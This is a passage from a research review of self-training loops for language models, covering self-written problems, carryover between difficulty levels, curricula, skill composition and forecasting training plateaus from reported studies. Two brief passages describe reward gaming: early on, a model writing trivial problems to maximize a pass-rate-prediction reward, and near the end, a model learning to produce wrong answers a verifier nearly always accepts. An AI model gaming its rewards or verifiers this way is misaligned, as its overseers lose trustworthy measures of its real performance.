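A loop could also write its own problems and seek outside help only when it gets stuck. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Path of Self-Evolving Large Language Models*, tried this with Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, using program problems like those in Absolute Zero. After writing a problem, the model predicts how many of its attempts will succeed. Its reward for writing is

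1 − |predicted pass rate − actual pass rate|.

A model could maximize this reward by writing trivial problems and predicting that it would solve them all, so the instructions also ask for medium-difficulty problems. The pass rate settled at about 60%.

If every attempt at a problem fails, the program scores the problem by the model's predicted difficulty and how unfamiliar the text is. It sends a few of the highest-scoring problems to a model with 32 billion parameters, and the smaller model trains on the larger model's correct solutions. This happened for only 157 of 12,800 problems.

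| Method | Average mathematics score |
|---|---|
| Starting model | 21.0% |
| Absolute Zero | 22.3% |
| Predicting pass rates, no outside solutions | 28.0% |
| With outside solutions | 32.3% |
| With outside solutions, chosen at random | 28.4% |
| With about twice as many outside solutions | 27.9% |

Most of the improvement came without outside solutions. The further 4.3 points suggest that a few well-placed outside solutions can help a lot, but well over half of that gain comes from five extra correct answers on a test of 40 problems. Using more outside solutions gave worse results. Zhang and colleagues think too many of them disrupt the model's own way of reasoning, but a difference this small could also be due to chance.

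Zhang and colleagues found that Absolute Zero raised the same 3-billion-parameter model's mathematics score by only 1.3 points, while Zhao and colleagues reported a gain of 7.7 points using a slightly different average. The benefits of self-written problems may depend heavily on the details of the training run.

### Training from topic names alone

In *On-Policy Self-Training* (October 2026), Sick, Hoyer and colleagues at Google and Ulm University describe a loop that needs neither human-written problems nor a program to check the answers. The model receives only a topic, such as "abstract algebra", and writes a question, a line of reasoning and an answer. The loop keeps a question only if the model gives the same answer both when it solves the question afresh and when it solves a reworded version. It then discards questions on which all the student's attempts already give that answer.

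Training uses self-distillation. The teacher copy receives the model's own reasoning and answer in place of a reference solution, so the answer serves as a hint to the teacher instead of a target for the student.

This makes the loop less sensitive to mistakes. When Sick and colleagues turned off the filters and replaced 75% of the answers with wrong ones, the score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, fell by 1.9 points, compared with 5.7 points when the student imitated the answers directly.

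With reasoning off, a small Gemma 4 model improved from 37.5% to 47.7% on MMLU. Its average over three tests rose from 38.3% to 45.6%, compared with 41.8% for the researchers' own version of R-Zero. With reasoning on, the average over four tests rose from 58.4% to 63.0%.

The hints evidently mattered here. The model reached only 40.6% on MMLU when its teacher had no hints, and 40.2% when the teacher had hints from a different problem. In the audits by Adhinarta and colleagues and by Qiu and Agarwal, by contrast, students did better when the teacher had no solution. There, the teacher could reason at length while the student answered directly, whereas Sick and colleagues kept the teacher and student in the same mode.

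The MMLU score stopped improving after about seven rounds, then held roughly steady. It was 43.1% after three rounds, 47.7% after seven, and 46.2% after both twelve and twenty. A teacher that averages the student's parameters over many steps probably helped prevent a collapse. Without this averaging, the final score was 38.1%.

Sick and colleagues acknowledge that their method "can only amplify existing knowledge". The filters make this limit hard to avoid because they admit a question only if the model can reproduce its answer without help, which excludes most problems far beyond its ability. They can still admit a wrong answer if the model repeats the same mistake.

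## Does practice on solvable problems carry over to unsolved ones?

Practice problems that a model writes for itself help it with a hard problem only if the practice carries over. The view that the limit on what a model can learn moves as the model improves also depends on carryover, because the model has to get better at problems it never solves by training on ones it does. Without carryover, the model can't learn from a problem until it has solved that problem at least once, so it needs outside help with any problem it never solves.

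The Rasch model assumes that a test-taker has a single ability that applies to all problems. Under this assumption, practice that raises the ability makes success more likely on every problem, including those the test-taker has never solved.

Suppose instead that a hard problem requires two separate skills. The model applies one correctly half the time and the other once in 500 attempts, so its pass rate is 0.1%. Perfecting the easier skill only doubles the pass rate, to 0.2%, and practicing it further doesn't help. Real problems probably draw on both general habits, such as checking one's work, and particular techniques, so carry-over is likely a matter of degree.

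### Easy problems that did not help with hard ones

Qu and colleagues tested whether practice on solvable problems carries over to unsolved ones while developing POPE. They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on 256 problems that it had failed in all 128 attempts. In other runs, they added 256 problems that the model solved about 30% of the time, or 256 that it solved about 60% of the time.

With the 30% problems in the mixture, the model at first improved faster on the hard problems than when it trained on those alone. Its progress then levelled off, and it ended up solving fewer of them within 32 attempts. With the 60% problems, it solved fewer still. POPE's guidance from human solutions raised the share solved within eight attempts by about 13% compared with the mixtures.

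The early gain suggests that something carried over. Dilution could explain part of the later shortfall, since every easy problem in a fixed-size batch takes the place of a hard one. But dilution should mainly slow progress, and here progress stopped early.

### Ray interference

Qu and colleagues attribute the early levelling off to ray interference, the tendency of a learner to keep improving on tasks where it already finds reward while stalling on tasks where it finds little. *Ray Interference* (Schaul, Borsa and colleagues, 2019) named the effect and identified two conditions for it. The tasks must share parameters but require conflicting updates to them, and the learner must generate its own training data, so that it learns slowly wherever it performs badly.

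Their smallest example has two tasks, each with one right action out of two. The learner has a separate adjustable score for each task and one shared score that favours the same action in both, although the right actions differ. Let J₁ and J₂ be the success rates. Under REINFORCE, J₂ changes at the rate

2[J₂(1 − J₂)]² − J₁(1 − J₁) × J₂(1 − J₂).

The first term is the gain from practising task 2, and the second is the damage from updates on task 1. If J₁ = 0.5 and J₂ = 0.1, the result is 0.0162 − 0.0225 = −0.0063, so the learner gets worse at the harder task even though it practises both equally.

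As the learner masters the easier task, J₁(1 − J₁) shrinks towards zero and the damage stops. By then J₂ may be very low. Even with no damage from the easier task, J₂ rises about 8,000 times more slowly at 0.001 than at 0.1. In this example the learner eventually masters both tasks, so ray interference predicts a long plateau rather than a permanent stop. With eight tasks, Schaul and colleagues found that each plateau took exponentially longer to overcome than the one before.

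The plateaus disappear in supervised learning, where the learner sees the right action even if it would rarely have chosen it. The size of its update is then proportional to 1 − p instead of p(1 − p). An algorithm that maximizes log p scales its updates the same way, so in theory it could avoid the plateaus too, but only with enough rollouts to find a success on the hard task.

Qu and colleagues demonstrated the effect on a language model with two problems. When they trained it on one hard problem alone, the model often got no reward until it happened to succeed, and after that it learned quickly. They then added an easy problem whose embedding (a list of numbers that represents a text's meaning) was not very similar to the hard one's. The model soon solved the easy problem but took far longer to learn the hard one than it had without the easy one.

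An equally easy but closely related problem did less harm. It is unclear whether it helped, because Qu and colleagues write in their main text that it slightly sped up training, but in a figure caption that it required many more steps. Two problems are also too few to show how common such conflicts are in a training set of thousands.

### Moving up one level at a time

Liu and colleagues studied whether the order of practice matters in loops that imitate correct answers, as STaR does. They compared two schedules that use the same number of questions from several levels of difficulty. An easy-to-hard curriculum uses one level per round, starting with the easiest, while the alternative uses an equal mixture of all levels in every round. They proved a guaranteed minimum score for each schedule and identified when the curriculum's minimum is higher.

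This requires enough questions per round, a good enough starting model and moderate steps between levels. Ordering the levels achieves little if they hardly differ, and if they are far apart, the model produces too few correct answers at each new level to train on.

The theorem assumes carry-over, though. It assumes that, for every model training might produce, the pass rate on level i is at most ((i + 1)/i)^β times the pass rate on level i + 1, where β is a constant. With β = 0.4, a model that solves 80% of level 1 must solve at least 61% of level 2. The theorem therefore concerns how to exploit carry-over, and evidence that carry-over exists has to come from experiments.

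Liu and colleagues first had Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct find the length of the shortest path between two points in a network. The curriculum's advantage grew and then shrank as the steps between levels widened. For most starting pass rates between 35% and 55%, the curriculum began to do better once each round had 2,000 to 3,000 questions.

They then trained Qwen3-8B for three rounds on topics from DeepMind Mathematics, which has easy, medium and hard versions. They assigned each round a different level, varied how much of the round came from that level, and split the rest equally between the other two. The table gives the change in pass@1, in percentage points, compared with an equal mixture.

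| Topic | 60% from the current level | 87% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding and subtracting several numbers | +7.7 | +17.1 | +10.6 |
| Multiplying and dividing several numbers | +4.8 | +12.3 | +10.5 |
| Remainders | +2.2 | +3.8 | +2.9 |
| Lowest common multiple | +0.3 | +1.0 | +2.7 |
| Roots to the nearest integer | +2.5 | −4.4 | −6.6 |
| Place value | +0.3 | −0.4 | −3.1 |

A partly ordered schedule did best on nine of the ten topics, and the strict curriculum did worse than the equal mixture on four. The researchers left out topics on which the schedule made less than one point of difference, so the typical benefit is smaller than in the table. The scores are also averages over all three levels, so we can't tell from them whether any problem went from never solved to sometimes solved.

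### Combining familiar skills

Many hard problems are chains of familiar steps, and a model could solve them by learning to combine what it already knows. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, tested this with 25 functions that alter strings of text, for example by deleting repeated letters. They taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to apply each function when given a meaningless name for it, such as "func_16". Then they trained it with GRPO and pass/fail rewards, either on single functions or on pairs in which one function's output becomes the other's input. They tested it on problems using functions left out of this second stage.

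Practice on single functions brought the model's accuracy on them to about 90%. If a pair only required applying two functions correctly, the model should have solved about 81% of pairs, but it solved fewer than 25%. On chains of three, more than half of its failures came from ignoring the chain, for instance by analysing only one function. Combining functions was evidently a separate skill that the model did not learn from practising them individually.

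Practice on pairs did teach the skill, and it carried over to longer chains. The model solved 64% of pairs, about 30% of chains of three (up from 5%) and 15% of chains of four (up from 1%). On chains of five, a model trained on both singles and pairs led the starting model by 4 percentage points with one attempt and by about 25 with 1,024 attempts. Yue and colleagues found the opposite pattern on ordinary benchmarks, where the starting model overtook the trained one as the number of attempts grew.

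Some of the skill carried over to Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Yuan and colleagues taught the model the basic steps of Countdown but gave it reinforcement learning only on strings. Its success rate on three-number puzzles was 35% after practice on a mixture of single functions and pairs, 20% after practice on single functions alone, and 17% with no reinforcement learning. A model that had practised combining functions but had never learned the basic steps of Countdown failed completely. On four-number puzzles, the best model's success rate was about 6%.

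The training method also mattered. When Yuan and colleagues fine-tuned the model on its correct answers to the same pairs, it never solved more than 2.6% of chains of three. *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies* reports that performance on a symbol-rewriting task levelled off with such fine-tuning, while a model trained with reinforcement learning went on to solve problems that the pretrained model rarely solved even with far more attempts.

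*Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) found the same asymmetry on data structures such as lists and search trees. Training on single operations improved those operations but did little for sequences of them, whereas training on sequences improved both. The difference was largest when the model had to work along several branches and then merge the results. Every version of the model was almost perfect on the individual steps, but as the problems got longer, the full-task accuracy of the version trained only on those steps soon fell to near zero.

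*OMEGA* (2025) trained models on pairs of separate mathematical skills, often to above 69% accuracy on each. The models still failed on almost all kinds of problems that needed both skills.

*Select and Improve* (2026) argues that this process needs more to start than Yuan and colleagues' results suggest. Its problems are chains of calculations in a finite number system. Reinforcement learning on chains of three to five calculations worked well if the earlier fine-tuning had included some chains of two. Without those examples, the model did not improve, although it could do each calculation separately. Yuan and colleagues needed no worked examples of combination, but they began with pairs, which their model sometimes solved. Starting with chains of three to five may have left too few successes to learn from.

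### When the starting knowledge is known

When researchers experiment on ordinary models, they can't be sure what the models saw in pretraining. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) avoided this problem in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* by pretraining their own 100-million-parameter models on artificial word problems that took 2 to 10 arithmetic operations to solve. They counted a solution as correct only if every step was right, which rules out most lucky guesses.

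They then applied GRPO to problems from one of several difficulty ranges. Practice on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the starting model sometimes solved within 128 attempts, raised pass@128 on problems with 15 to 20 operations, which it almost never solved. They report pass@128 gains of up to 42%. On problems within the pretraining range, no choice of practice problems raised pass@128, although pass@1 improved. The sharpening view and the moving-limit view could therefore both be right about the problems their supporters have tested.

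Practice carried the same arithmetic over to another story setting only when pretraining had included enough basic problems from that setting. In another experiment, the pretraining data covered one setting thoroughly but included only the simplest problems, with two operations, from a second. Half of the later practice problems came from the second setting. Reinforcement learning failed there when the second setting had made up 0.1% or less of the pretraining data. With 1%, the model improved even on problems with 20 operations.

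### Training at one level and testing at the others

The most systematic evidence against broad carry-over comes from Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*. They used the results of thousands of language models on six benchmarks to estimate the difficulty of every question with the Rasch model. They then sorted each benchmark into ten equal groups by difficulty, fine-tuned each of seven models (1 to 14 billion parameters) on one group at a time, and tested it on the other nine.

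The gains were largest on groups close in difficulty to the training group and shrank as the difference grew. When the difference was large, accuracy sometimes fell below that of the untrained model. On MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test, training on the easiest group helped with neighbouring groups but much less with those from about the middle of the difficulty scale upwards. Training on the hardest group of BBH, a set of reasoning tasks, made models worse at easy questions. On GSM8K, the gains carried over moderately for the Qwen models and hardly at all for the Llama models.

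Kordi and colleagues conclude that earlier studies may have overestimated carry-over between easy and hard problems, in both directions. For example, Hase and colleagues reported in 2024 that models trained on easy data did almost as well on hard questions as models trained on hard data. Many such studies relied at least partly on human judgements of difficulty, which are a poor guide to how hard a question is for a model. On the MATH benchmark, the number of reasoning steps had a correlation of −0.08 with measured difficulty. A "hard" set chosen by people can therefore contain many questions that are easy for a model.

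This is good evidence that practice doesn't always help with everything, but it's a weak test of what a self-training loop could do. The models imitated answers they were given instead of learning from their own attempts, and both Yuan and colleagues and He and colleagues found that imitation generalized worse than reinforcement learning. The groups were also small. A tenth of GSM8K's 1,319 questions is about 132, which gives a model little chance to learn a general skill.

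The result also shows a limit of the Rasch model. A single ability scale can describe the differences between thousands of finished models reasonably well, because a model with better pretraining tends to be better at everything. But a short period of practice doesn't necessarily move a model along that scale.

### Gap, relatedness, order and scale

These results conflict much less if carry-over weakens as the gap in difficulty between practiced and unsolved problems grows. Zhang and colleagues found that practice on problems with 11–14 operations carried over to problems with 15–20, and Yuan and colleagues found that carry-over weakened with each function added to the chain. The gap was larger in Qu's experiment. The starting model solved the hard problems in about 0.6% of fresh attempts, which puts them roughly 4.3 points on the Rasch scale above the problems it solved 30% of the time and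 5.5 points above those it solved 60% of the time. The mixtures contained no problems with difficulty between the hard problems and these easier ones.

*On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (2026) gives a theoretical reason why the spacing of difficulty levels would matter. In the paper's mathematical model, closely spaced levels produce a "relay", in which progress at one level brings the next within reach while the current one still provides a strong training signal, whereas large gaps produce long plateaus.

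Distance can't fully explain when practice carries over, because practice on single functions didn't carry over even to pairs. The practice has to include whatever makes the harder problem hard. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) saw this in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, where models trained on Countdown learned to solve puzzles with more numbers and with unfamiliar structures, but remained unreliable on some structures that involved no more levels of calculation than the ones they had mastered. In the DELTA puzzles, a warm-up on colour patterns led to success, while an equally difficult warm-up on binary numbers did not.

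The order of the problems seems to matter less than either. Yuan and colleagues got strong results from a plain mixture of single functions and pairs, and the best schedules in Liu's experiments kept some problems from every level. A mixture is probably harmful mainly when its easy problems are unrelated to the hard ones and no problems of intermediate difficulty connect them.

Model size doesn't separate the successes from the failures either. Practice carried over in models with 100 million parameters but not in one with 4 billion. *Composition-RL* (2026) joined ordinary mathematics problems into pairs in which the second problem requires the answer to the first, then compared training on these pairs with training on the original problems.

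| Model size (billions of parameters) | Chains of three, after original problems | Chains of three, after pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 40.3% | 69.4% |
| 8 | 46.4% | 73.7% |
| 14 | 70.1% | 80.4% |
| 30 | 58.5% | 78.4% |

Practice on pairs helped at every size. But the models trained on the original problems already solved many of the chains, so the experiment shows that practice carries over to harder problems, without showing that it carries over to problems the models couldn't solve at all. All of these models are also small by current standards, and practice could carry over further in the largest models.

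### An experiment that could decide the rest

The best evidence that practice can bring nearly unsolvable problems within reach comes from artificial tasks, whose designers know which steps a solution needs and can build practice problems to match. The clearest failure comes from natural mathematics, with practice problems chosen only by pass rate. A decisive experiment would use natural problems and vary the gap and the relatedness separately:

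1. Find 100 theorems that a model fails to prove in 30,000 attempts each, with a proof checker as the verifier. This puts each pass rate below about 0.01% with 95% confidence.
2. For each theorem, collect related practice problems with pass rates of about 50%, 10% and 1%, and unrelated ones with the same pass rates.
3. Train separate copies of the model on the related problems in order of difficulty, the related problems mixed together, the unrelated problems, and only the related problems with pass rates near 50%. Give every copy the same number of rollouts, and keep the theorems themselves out of training.
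4. Give each trained copy, and the untrained model, another 30,000 attempts at every theorem.

The untrained model's second batch would show how many theorems become "solvable" by luck. Each copy would need 3 million test attempts, compared with about 5.3 million rollouts in the whole training run of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, so the experiment would take a lot of compute but is possible. Repeating it with a much larger model would test the effect of scale.

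If related and unrelated practice worked equally well, the gains would come mostly from an ability shared across problems, and a loop could advance on almost any supply of medium-difficulty problems. If only related practice worked, progress would depend on finding the right intermediate problems for each unsolved one. If neither worked, even with small steps in difficulty, the case for outside help would be much stronger.

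## Can a plateau be predicted?

If practice raises a single ability that applies to every problem, a list of problem difficulties is enough to forecast when training will slow down. If different problems need different skills, a forecaster also has to know whether practice on one problem helps with another. Some forecasts derive the slowdown from a theory of how the loop learns, while others fit a curve to the first part of a training run and extend it.

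### A forecast from the Rasch model

The Rasch model and the mixed-group formula together give a simple forecast. It is only an illustration, with invented difficulties and an invented rule for how fast the model learns:

1. Give every problem a difficulty on the Rasch scale. The model's ability then determines its pass rate p on each problem.
2. Compute the chance that eight rollouts form a mixed group, and average it over all the problems.
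3. Let ability grow in proportion to that average. One unit of time is how long the model would take to gain one point of ability if every group were mixed.

Suppose half the problems have the same difficulty and the other half are 8 points harder. The model's ability starts equal to the difficulty of the easy problems, so it solves them half the time, and about 50% of all groups are mixed. Progress is slowest when its ability is halfway between the two difficulties. At that point it solves 98.2% of its attempts at easy problems and 1.8% of its attempts at hard ones, and only 13.5% of groups are mixed. If the hard problems are instead 16 points harder than the easy ones, the share of mixed groups at the halfway point falls to about 0.27%.

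The table shows how long the model takes to go from solving the easy problems half the time to solving the hard ones half the time.

| Gap between clusters | Mixed groups halfway, one ability | Time to cross, one ability | Time to cross, separate skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 points | 13.5% | 30 | 755 |
| 16 points | 0.27% | 1,190 | 2.2 million |

At its starting speed, a model with one ability would cross these gaps in 16 and 32 units of time. The smaller gap takes about twice as long as that, and the larger one takes 37 times as long. For 97% of the longer run, the average pass rate stays between 49% and 51%. Someone watching the score would likely conclude that the model had learned half the problems and could not learn the rest.

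The forecast predicts continued improvement because it assumes that all the problems draw on one shared ability. Under this assumption, the model still occasionally fails an easy problem, and learning from that failure also makes it slightly more likely to solve the hard ones.

The last column drops this assumption and gives each cluster its own skill, which grows only through mixed groups in that cluster. With a 16-point gap, the pass rate on the hard problems starts at about one in 9 million. The model with one ability crosses this gap in 1,190 units, but in that time the skill for the hard problems grows by only about 0.0005 points. Under the formula, the model still reaches the hard problems after 2.2 million units, but only because the formula adds up tiny fractions of a mixed group. In a real run, the skill can't grow until the model samples a correct answer, and no practical run would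 sample one here, so the model would never reach the hard cluster.

Larger groups do little to shorten the plateau. Using 64 rollouts instead of 8 raises the halfway share from 0.27% to 2.1%, but each group also takes eight times as much compute. Adding problems of intermediate difficulty helps far more. If a third of the problems lie midway between the two clusters, a model with one ability covers the 16 points in about 91 units instead of 1,190.

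### Why wide gaps produce long stalls

In the Rasch forecast, the link between mixed groups and learning is an assumption. *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* derives a similar pattern from the mathematics of REINFORCE. Its model is a small transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models. The transformer can already carry out any single step of a task almost perfectly, but must learn to carry out L steps in the right order. It gets a reward only if the final result is correct.

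Let Δ be the probability of the right next step minus the probability of a typical unrelated wrong one. Apart from lucky guesses, the success rate is close to Δ^L, and the push from training is proportional to

Δ^L × (1 − Δ).

The first factor is tiny while the model still fails long chains, and the second is tiny once the model has mastered every step. The push is greatest at Δ = 0.83 for chains of 5 steps and at Δ = 0.97 for chains of 35 steps.

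Closely spaced lengths work well because longer chains start to provide a noticeable training signal before the signal from shorter ones fades. If the next length is too much longer, the model must become almost perfect on the short chains before the long ones provide a noticeable signal, and by then the short chains provide very little. In that case, the theory predicts a long stretch with almost no reward on the long chains, followed by rapid improvement.

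Tests on multiplication fit the first half of this prediction. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct for 1,000 steps with eight rollouts per problem. When every problem was to multiply two five-digit numbers, accuracy stayed at zero. They also compared a mixture of all lengths from three to nine digits with a mixture of only three, six and nine. On the first mixture, the model learned each length soon after the one before it. On the second, it never solved the nine-digit problems, although they made up a third of the training set instead of a seventh. The intermediate lengths evidently helped more than extra practice on the longest problems.

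The prediction of a late jump is harder to check. In a smaller artificial experiment with chains of 5 and 35 steps, reward on the longer chains was still near zero when training ended. The result doesn't show whether the plateau would eventually have ended. The theory also varies only the length of the problem, so it can't predict what happens when a hard problem needs a rare technique that the easier ones never use.

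### A ceiling set by the number of correct answers

Loops that imitate correct answers can level off even when all the questions are of the same type. Liu and colleagues, whose easy-to-hard theorem assumes that practice carries over, also analysed this simpler case. In each round, the model answers n questions once and trains on its correct answers. Leaving out a small correction for sampling luck, they prove that, with high probability, the next score is at least

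1 − γ − K / √(n × current score).

Here γ is a small share of questions on which the model may do much worse than its average, and K is a constant. The product under the square root is roughly the number of correct answers the round yields, so a higher score in one round raises the guarantee for the next.

The guarantee stops rising as it approaches a fixed point, a score at which the formula's output equals its input. For example, if γ is zero and K/√n is 0.3, a loop that starts at 20% has a guaranteed score of 33% after one round, followed by 48%, 57%, 60% and 61%, approaching a fixed point at 62%. There is another fixed point at 11.5%. A loop that starts below it, at 10%, has a guarantee of only 5% after one round and none after that, because each round yields too few correct answers to support the next.

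Larger samples move the two fixed points further apart. With four times as many questions, K/√n falls to 0.15, the lower point drops to 2.4%, and the upper one rises to 84%. A weaker model can therefore start the process, and the guarantee rises further before it levels off.

These points limit only what Liu and colleagues can guarantee. A loop may do much better than its guarantee, and one that starts below the lower point may still improve. K also depends on how many different models the training could produce, which nobody knows for a large neural network. The formula therefore predicts the general shape of the curve, but not that a particular run will stop at 62%.

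The researchers tested six models over three rounds on GSM8K:

| Model | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 3.0% | 3.6% | 3.1% | 2.7% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 6.1% | 7.0% | 6.0% | 5.6% |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 10.4% | 11.8% | 13.0% | 13.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 18.1% | 19.2% | 20.2% | 20.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 27.5% | 28.7% | 29.8% | 30.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 38.6% | 41.5% | 43.1% | 43.8% |

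The two weakest models improved once and then fell back, which is consistent with the lower fixed point. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's gains vanished after two rounds and the largest model's shrank steadily, but Qwen3-8B was still gaining almost a point per round at the end. Three rounds are too few to locate a ceiling. The scores are also unusually low. Models of this size can normally solve most of GSM8K, so the set-up probably restricted how much they could reason.

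The evidence on sample size is stronger. With 600 questions per round, Qwen3-8B fell from 27.5% to 21.6% in the first round and recovered only to 23.5% by the third. With 2,400 questions it reached 30.7%, and with up to 16 attempts per question as well, 32.9%. The same model therefore got worse or better on the same test depending on how many correct answers it could collect.

### When the model judges its own answers

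A loop without an outside verifier improves from a different source and stops improving for different reasons. In *Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap* (Sun, Liang and colleagues, 2025), the model is both solver and verifier. As solver, it writes one answer. As verifier, it writes several answers, scores them, discards those with low scores, and picks the remaining answer to which it assigns the highest probability per token. It then trains on the answers it picked, and can improve as long as they are better than the ones it writes as solver.

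The researchers measure both roles by uncertainty, the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives its answer. They assume that both uncertainties fall at rates that depend on the gap between them, with the solver's falling faster. If the rates are proportional to the gap, the gap shrinks exponentially, by the same fraction in each equal stretch of training:

gap at time t = initial gap × e^(−k(α − β)t).

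Here α and β set how fast the solver's and verifier's uncertainties fall, and k sets how strongly the gap drives both. The full version lets the gap settle above zero, because a model may remain better at verifying than at solving.

In this theory, a model has more room to improve if it is much better at recognizing good answers than at writing them. Suppose the solver's uncertainty starts at 100 and the verifier's at 80, and the solver's falls twice as fast. The gap closes when the solver's has dropped by 40 and the verifier's by 20, so both end at 60. If the verifier's had started at 90, both would have ended at 80.

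Sun, Liang and colleagues fitted exponential curves to ten passes of training with Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model, on two sets of mathematics problems. The curves explained more than 90% of the variation in uncertainty. They describe the runs well, but this is a weak test of prediction because they were fitted to all ten passes. Many other smooth curves that level off would fit about as well. The researchers suggest estimating the parameters from the first few passes and using them to decide how long to train. A better test would compare a forecast made this way with the remaining passes.

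Uncertainty is also an imperfect substitute for accuracy. In these experiments, uncertainty fell as accuracy rose, and Phi-4-mini's accuracy on the harder set of training problems went from 30.3% to 45.1%. But in the majority-vote loops that Shafayat and colleagues studied, the model ended up giving the same wrong answer to almost every problem. Such a model would have very low uncertainty, so anyone forecasting from uncertainty would mistake the collapse for success.

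The theory predicts that outside information can move the limit. When the researchers replaced some of the selected answers with answers from DeepSeek-V3, a much stronger model, average accuracy on the harder problems rose by a further 1.2 points for Phi-4-mini and 3.4 points for Llama-3.2-3B. On GSM8K, the outside answers made almost no difference to Phi-4-mini and lowered Llama's score by 0.8 points. Adding the outside answers early, late or evenly through training changed the results by at most 2.2 points.

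### Extending a curve from the early part of a run

Developers who only want to know whether a long run is worth its cost can skip the theory and extrapolate. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU hours finding out how well this works. They fitted an S-shaped curve to the average pass rate R after an amount of compute C:

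R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B).

R₀ is the starting pass rate and A is the ceiling. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. If B = 1.7, close to the value in their longest run, the model has made 2% of its total gain at a tenth of C_mid and 98% at ten times C_mid.

The researchers trained models with ScaleRL, a recipe that combines several existing improvements to methods like GRPO. They measured the pass rate on 1,000 mathematics problems held out from the training set, with 16 attempts at each. The longest run trained a model with 8 billion parameters for 100,000 GPU hours. A curve fitted to the first 50,000 hours predicted that the pass rate would level off at 0.645, and a curve fitted to the whole run put the ceiling at 0.655. That difference is within the variation between three shorter repeat runs, whose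 ceilings varied by up to 0.015 either way. A larger model also stayed close to its forecast when the researchers extended its run from 16,000 to 45,000 GPU hours.

The predicted ceiling depended heavily on the choice of curve. A power law, the usual choice for pretraining, predicted 1.0 from the same early data, which would mean solving every problem on every attempt. When the researchers left out the first 5,000 hours instead of the first 1,500, the power law gave 0.74, while the S-shaped curve still gave 0.645.

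This is the best evidence that a plateau can be predicted, but it comes from a favourable case. The forecast used half of the run, the problems all came from one collection, and training was stable. Khatri and colleagues tried some recipes that broke down before a curve could be useful. Their initial recipe became unstable after about 3,500 GPU hours, when more than a tenth of its answers were hitting the length limit.

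Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, tested extrapolation under less favourable conditions. They trained one copy of Qwen3-14B-Base on 48,000 mathematics problems and another on the same problems plus 5,000 programming problems. They fitted curves to the first 200 steps, then continued training to step 350, which nearly doubled the compute. They compared the S-shaped curve with a logarithmic one, in which each doubling of compute adds the same number of points.

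A straight line and an S-shaped curve both fitted the first 200 steps closely, and the two were often nearly impossible to tell apart. After that, the model trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the straight line, while the one trained on both subjects levelled off like the S-shaped curve. It was therefore hard to tell from the early scores which run was approaching a plateau.

Cheng and colleagues explain why. In their theory of how a model comes to favour some strategies over others, both formulas closely approximate the same learning curve over a short stretch, so both should fit early results well whichever one is right. The straight line would eventually pass 100%, so it cannot hold forever, but it can hold for as long as a developer can afford to keep training.

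Predictions were also less reliable on programming and planning tests than on mathematics, and scores on individual tests were noisier than the average across tests. When Khatri and colleagues used small batches of questions, scores on outside benchmarks stopped improving early, while the pass rate on held-out problems from the training collection kept rising. A forecast for one set of problems may therefore not hold for another.

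Even an accurate forecast of the average pass rate doesn't show which problems will become solvable. A ceiling of 0.645 could mean that the model always solves 64.5% of problems and never solves the rest, or that it solves every problem 64.5% of the time. In experiments by Cheng and colleagues, training on mathematics raised pass@1 on the AIME 2024 competition but lowered pass@1024. On BoxNet, a planning task that the starting model rarely solved, it raised pass@1 from 3.8% to 9.9% and pass@1024 from 34% to 51%. Forecasting which problems will become solvable would require fitting curves to pass@k or to individual problems.

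### What a usable forecast has to measure

A forecast of when a loop will run out of problems needs more than past scores. At a minimum, it should include:

- **The spread of difficulty.** The forecaster needs pass rates for a sample of problems, with enough attempts to distinguish 1% from 0.01%. An average score cannot reveal a gap in difficulty.
- **Carry-over.** Training briefly on one group of problems and testing on the others would show whether they share an ability. In the two-cluster example with a 16-point gap, this decides between a wait of 1,190 units and one of 2.2 million.
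- **Forgetting.** The forecaster has to count how many solved problems the model loses as well as how many new ones it gains.
- **Verifier errors.** A sample of accepted and rejected answers, checked by hand, would show how often the verifier is wrong.

Forgetting can cause a plateau that the Rasch forecast would miss. *RLoop* (2025) tracked both gains and losses during RLVR and found that the model kept learning to solve new problems throughout training, but progress stalled because it came to forget old ones just as fast. If a model learns 10% of the problems it can't yet solve in each period and forgets 5% of those it can, the share it can solve will settle at two thirds, where gains and losses balance. At that point, the training set may still contain plenty of mixed groups, and the model may still be learning as fast as before from each one.

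Some of these measurements soon go out of date. Duncun and colleagues found that a problem's measured pass rate was a poor guide to its current pass rate after about 100 training steps, but that the ranking of problems by difficulty within a subject held for several hundred. A forecaster can therefore reuse the ranking for a while but must keep measuring the model's ability. An ordinary schedule would return to each of their problems only about once every 580 steps, so the forecaster has to estimate most pass rates.

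Verifier errors can change the accuracy that training reaches as well as how quickly it gets there. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) presents a theory in which the outcome depends on an index J, the share of correct answers the verifier accepts minus the share of wrong answers it accepts. If a verifier accepts 90% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones, J is 0.7 and the model still learns, but more slowly than with a perfect verifier. If it accepts 40% of correct answers and 50% of wrong ones, J is −0.1 and training drives accuracy down to zero. At J = 0, the verifier's judgments contain no information about which answers are right.

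The theory gives the same result for any positive J, as long as the model starts with some chance of success. With a real verifier, however, J can fall during training, because the model may discover a kind of wrong answer that the verifier nearly always accepts and produce more of it. A forecast based only on J at the start would miss this.

### What would make the forecast wrong

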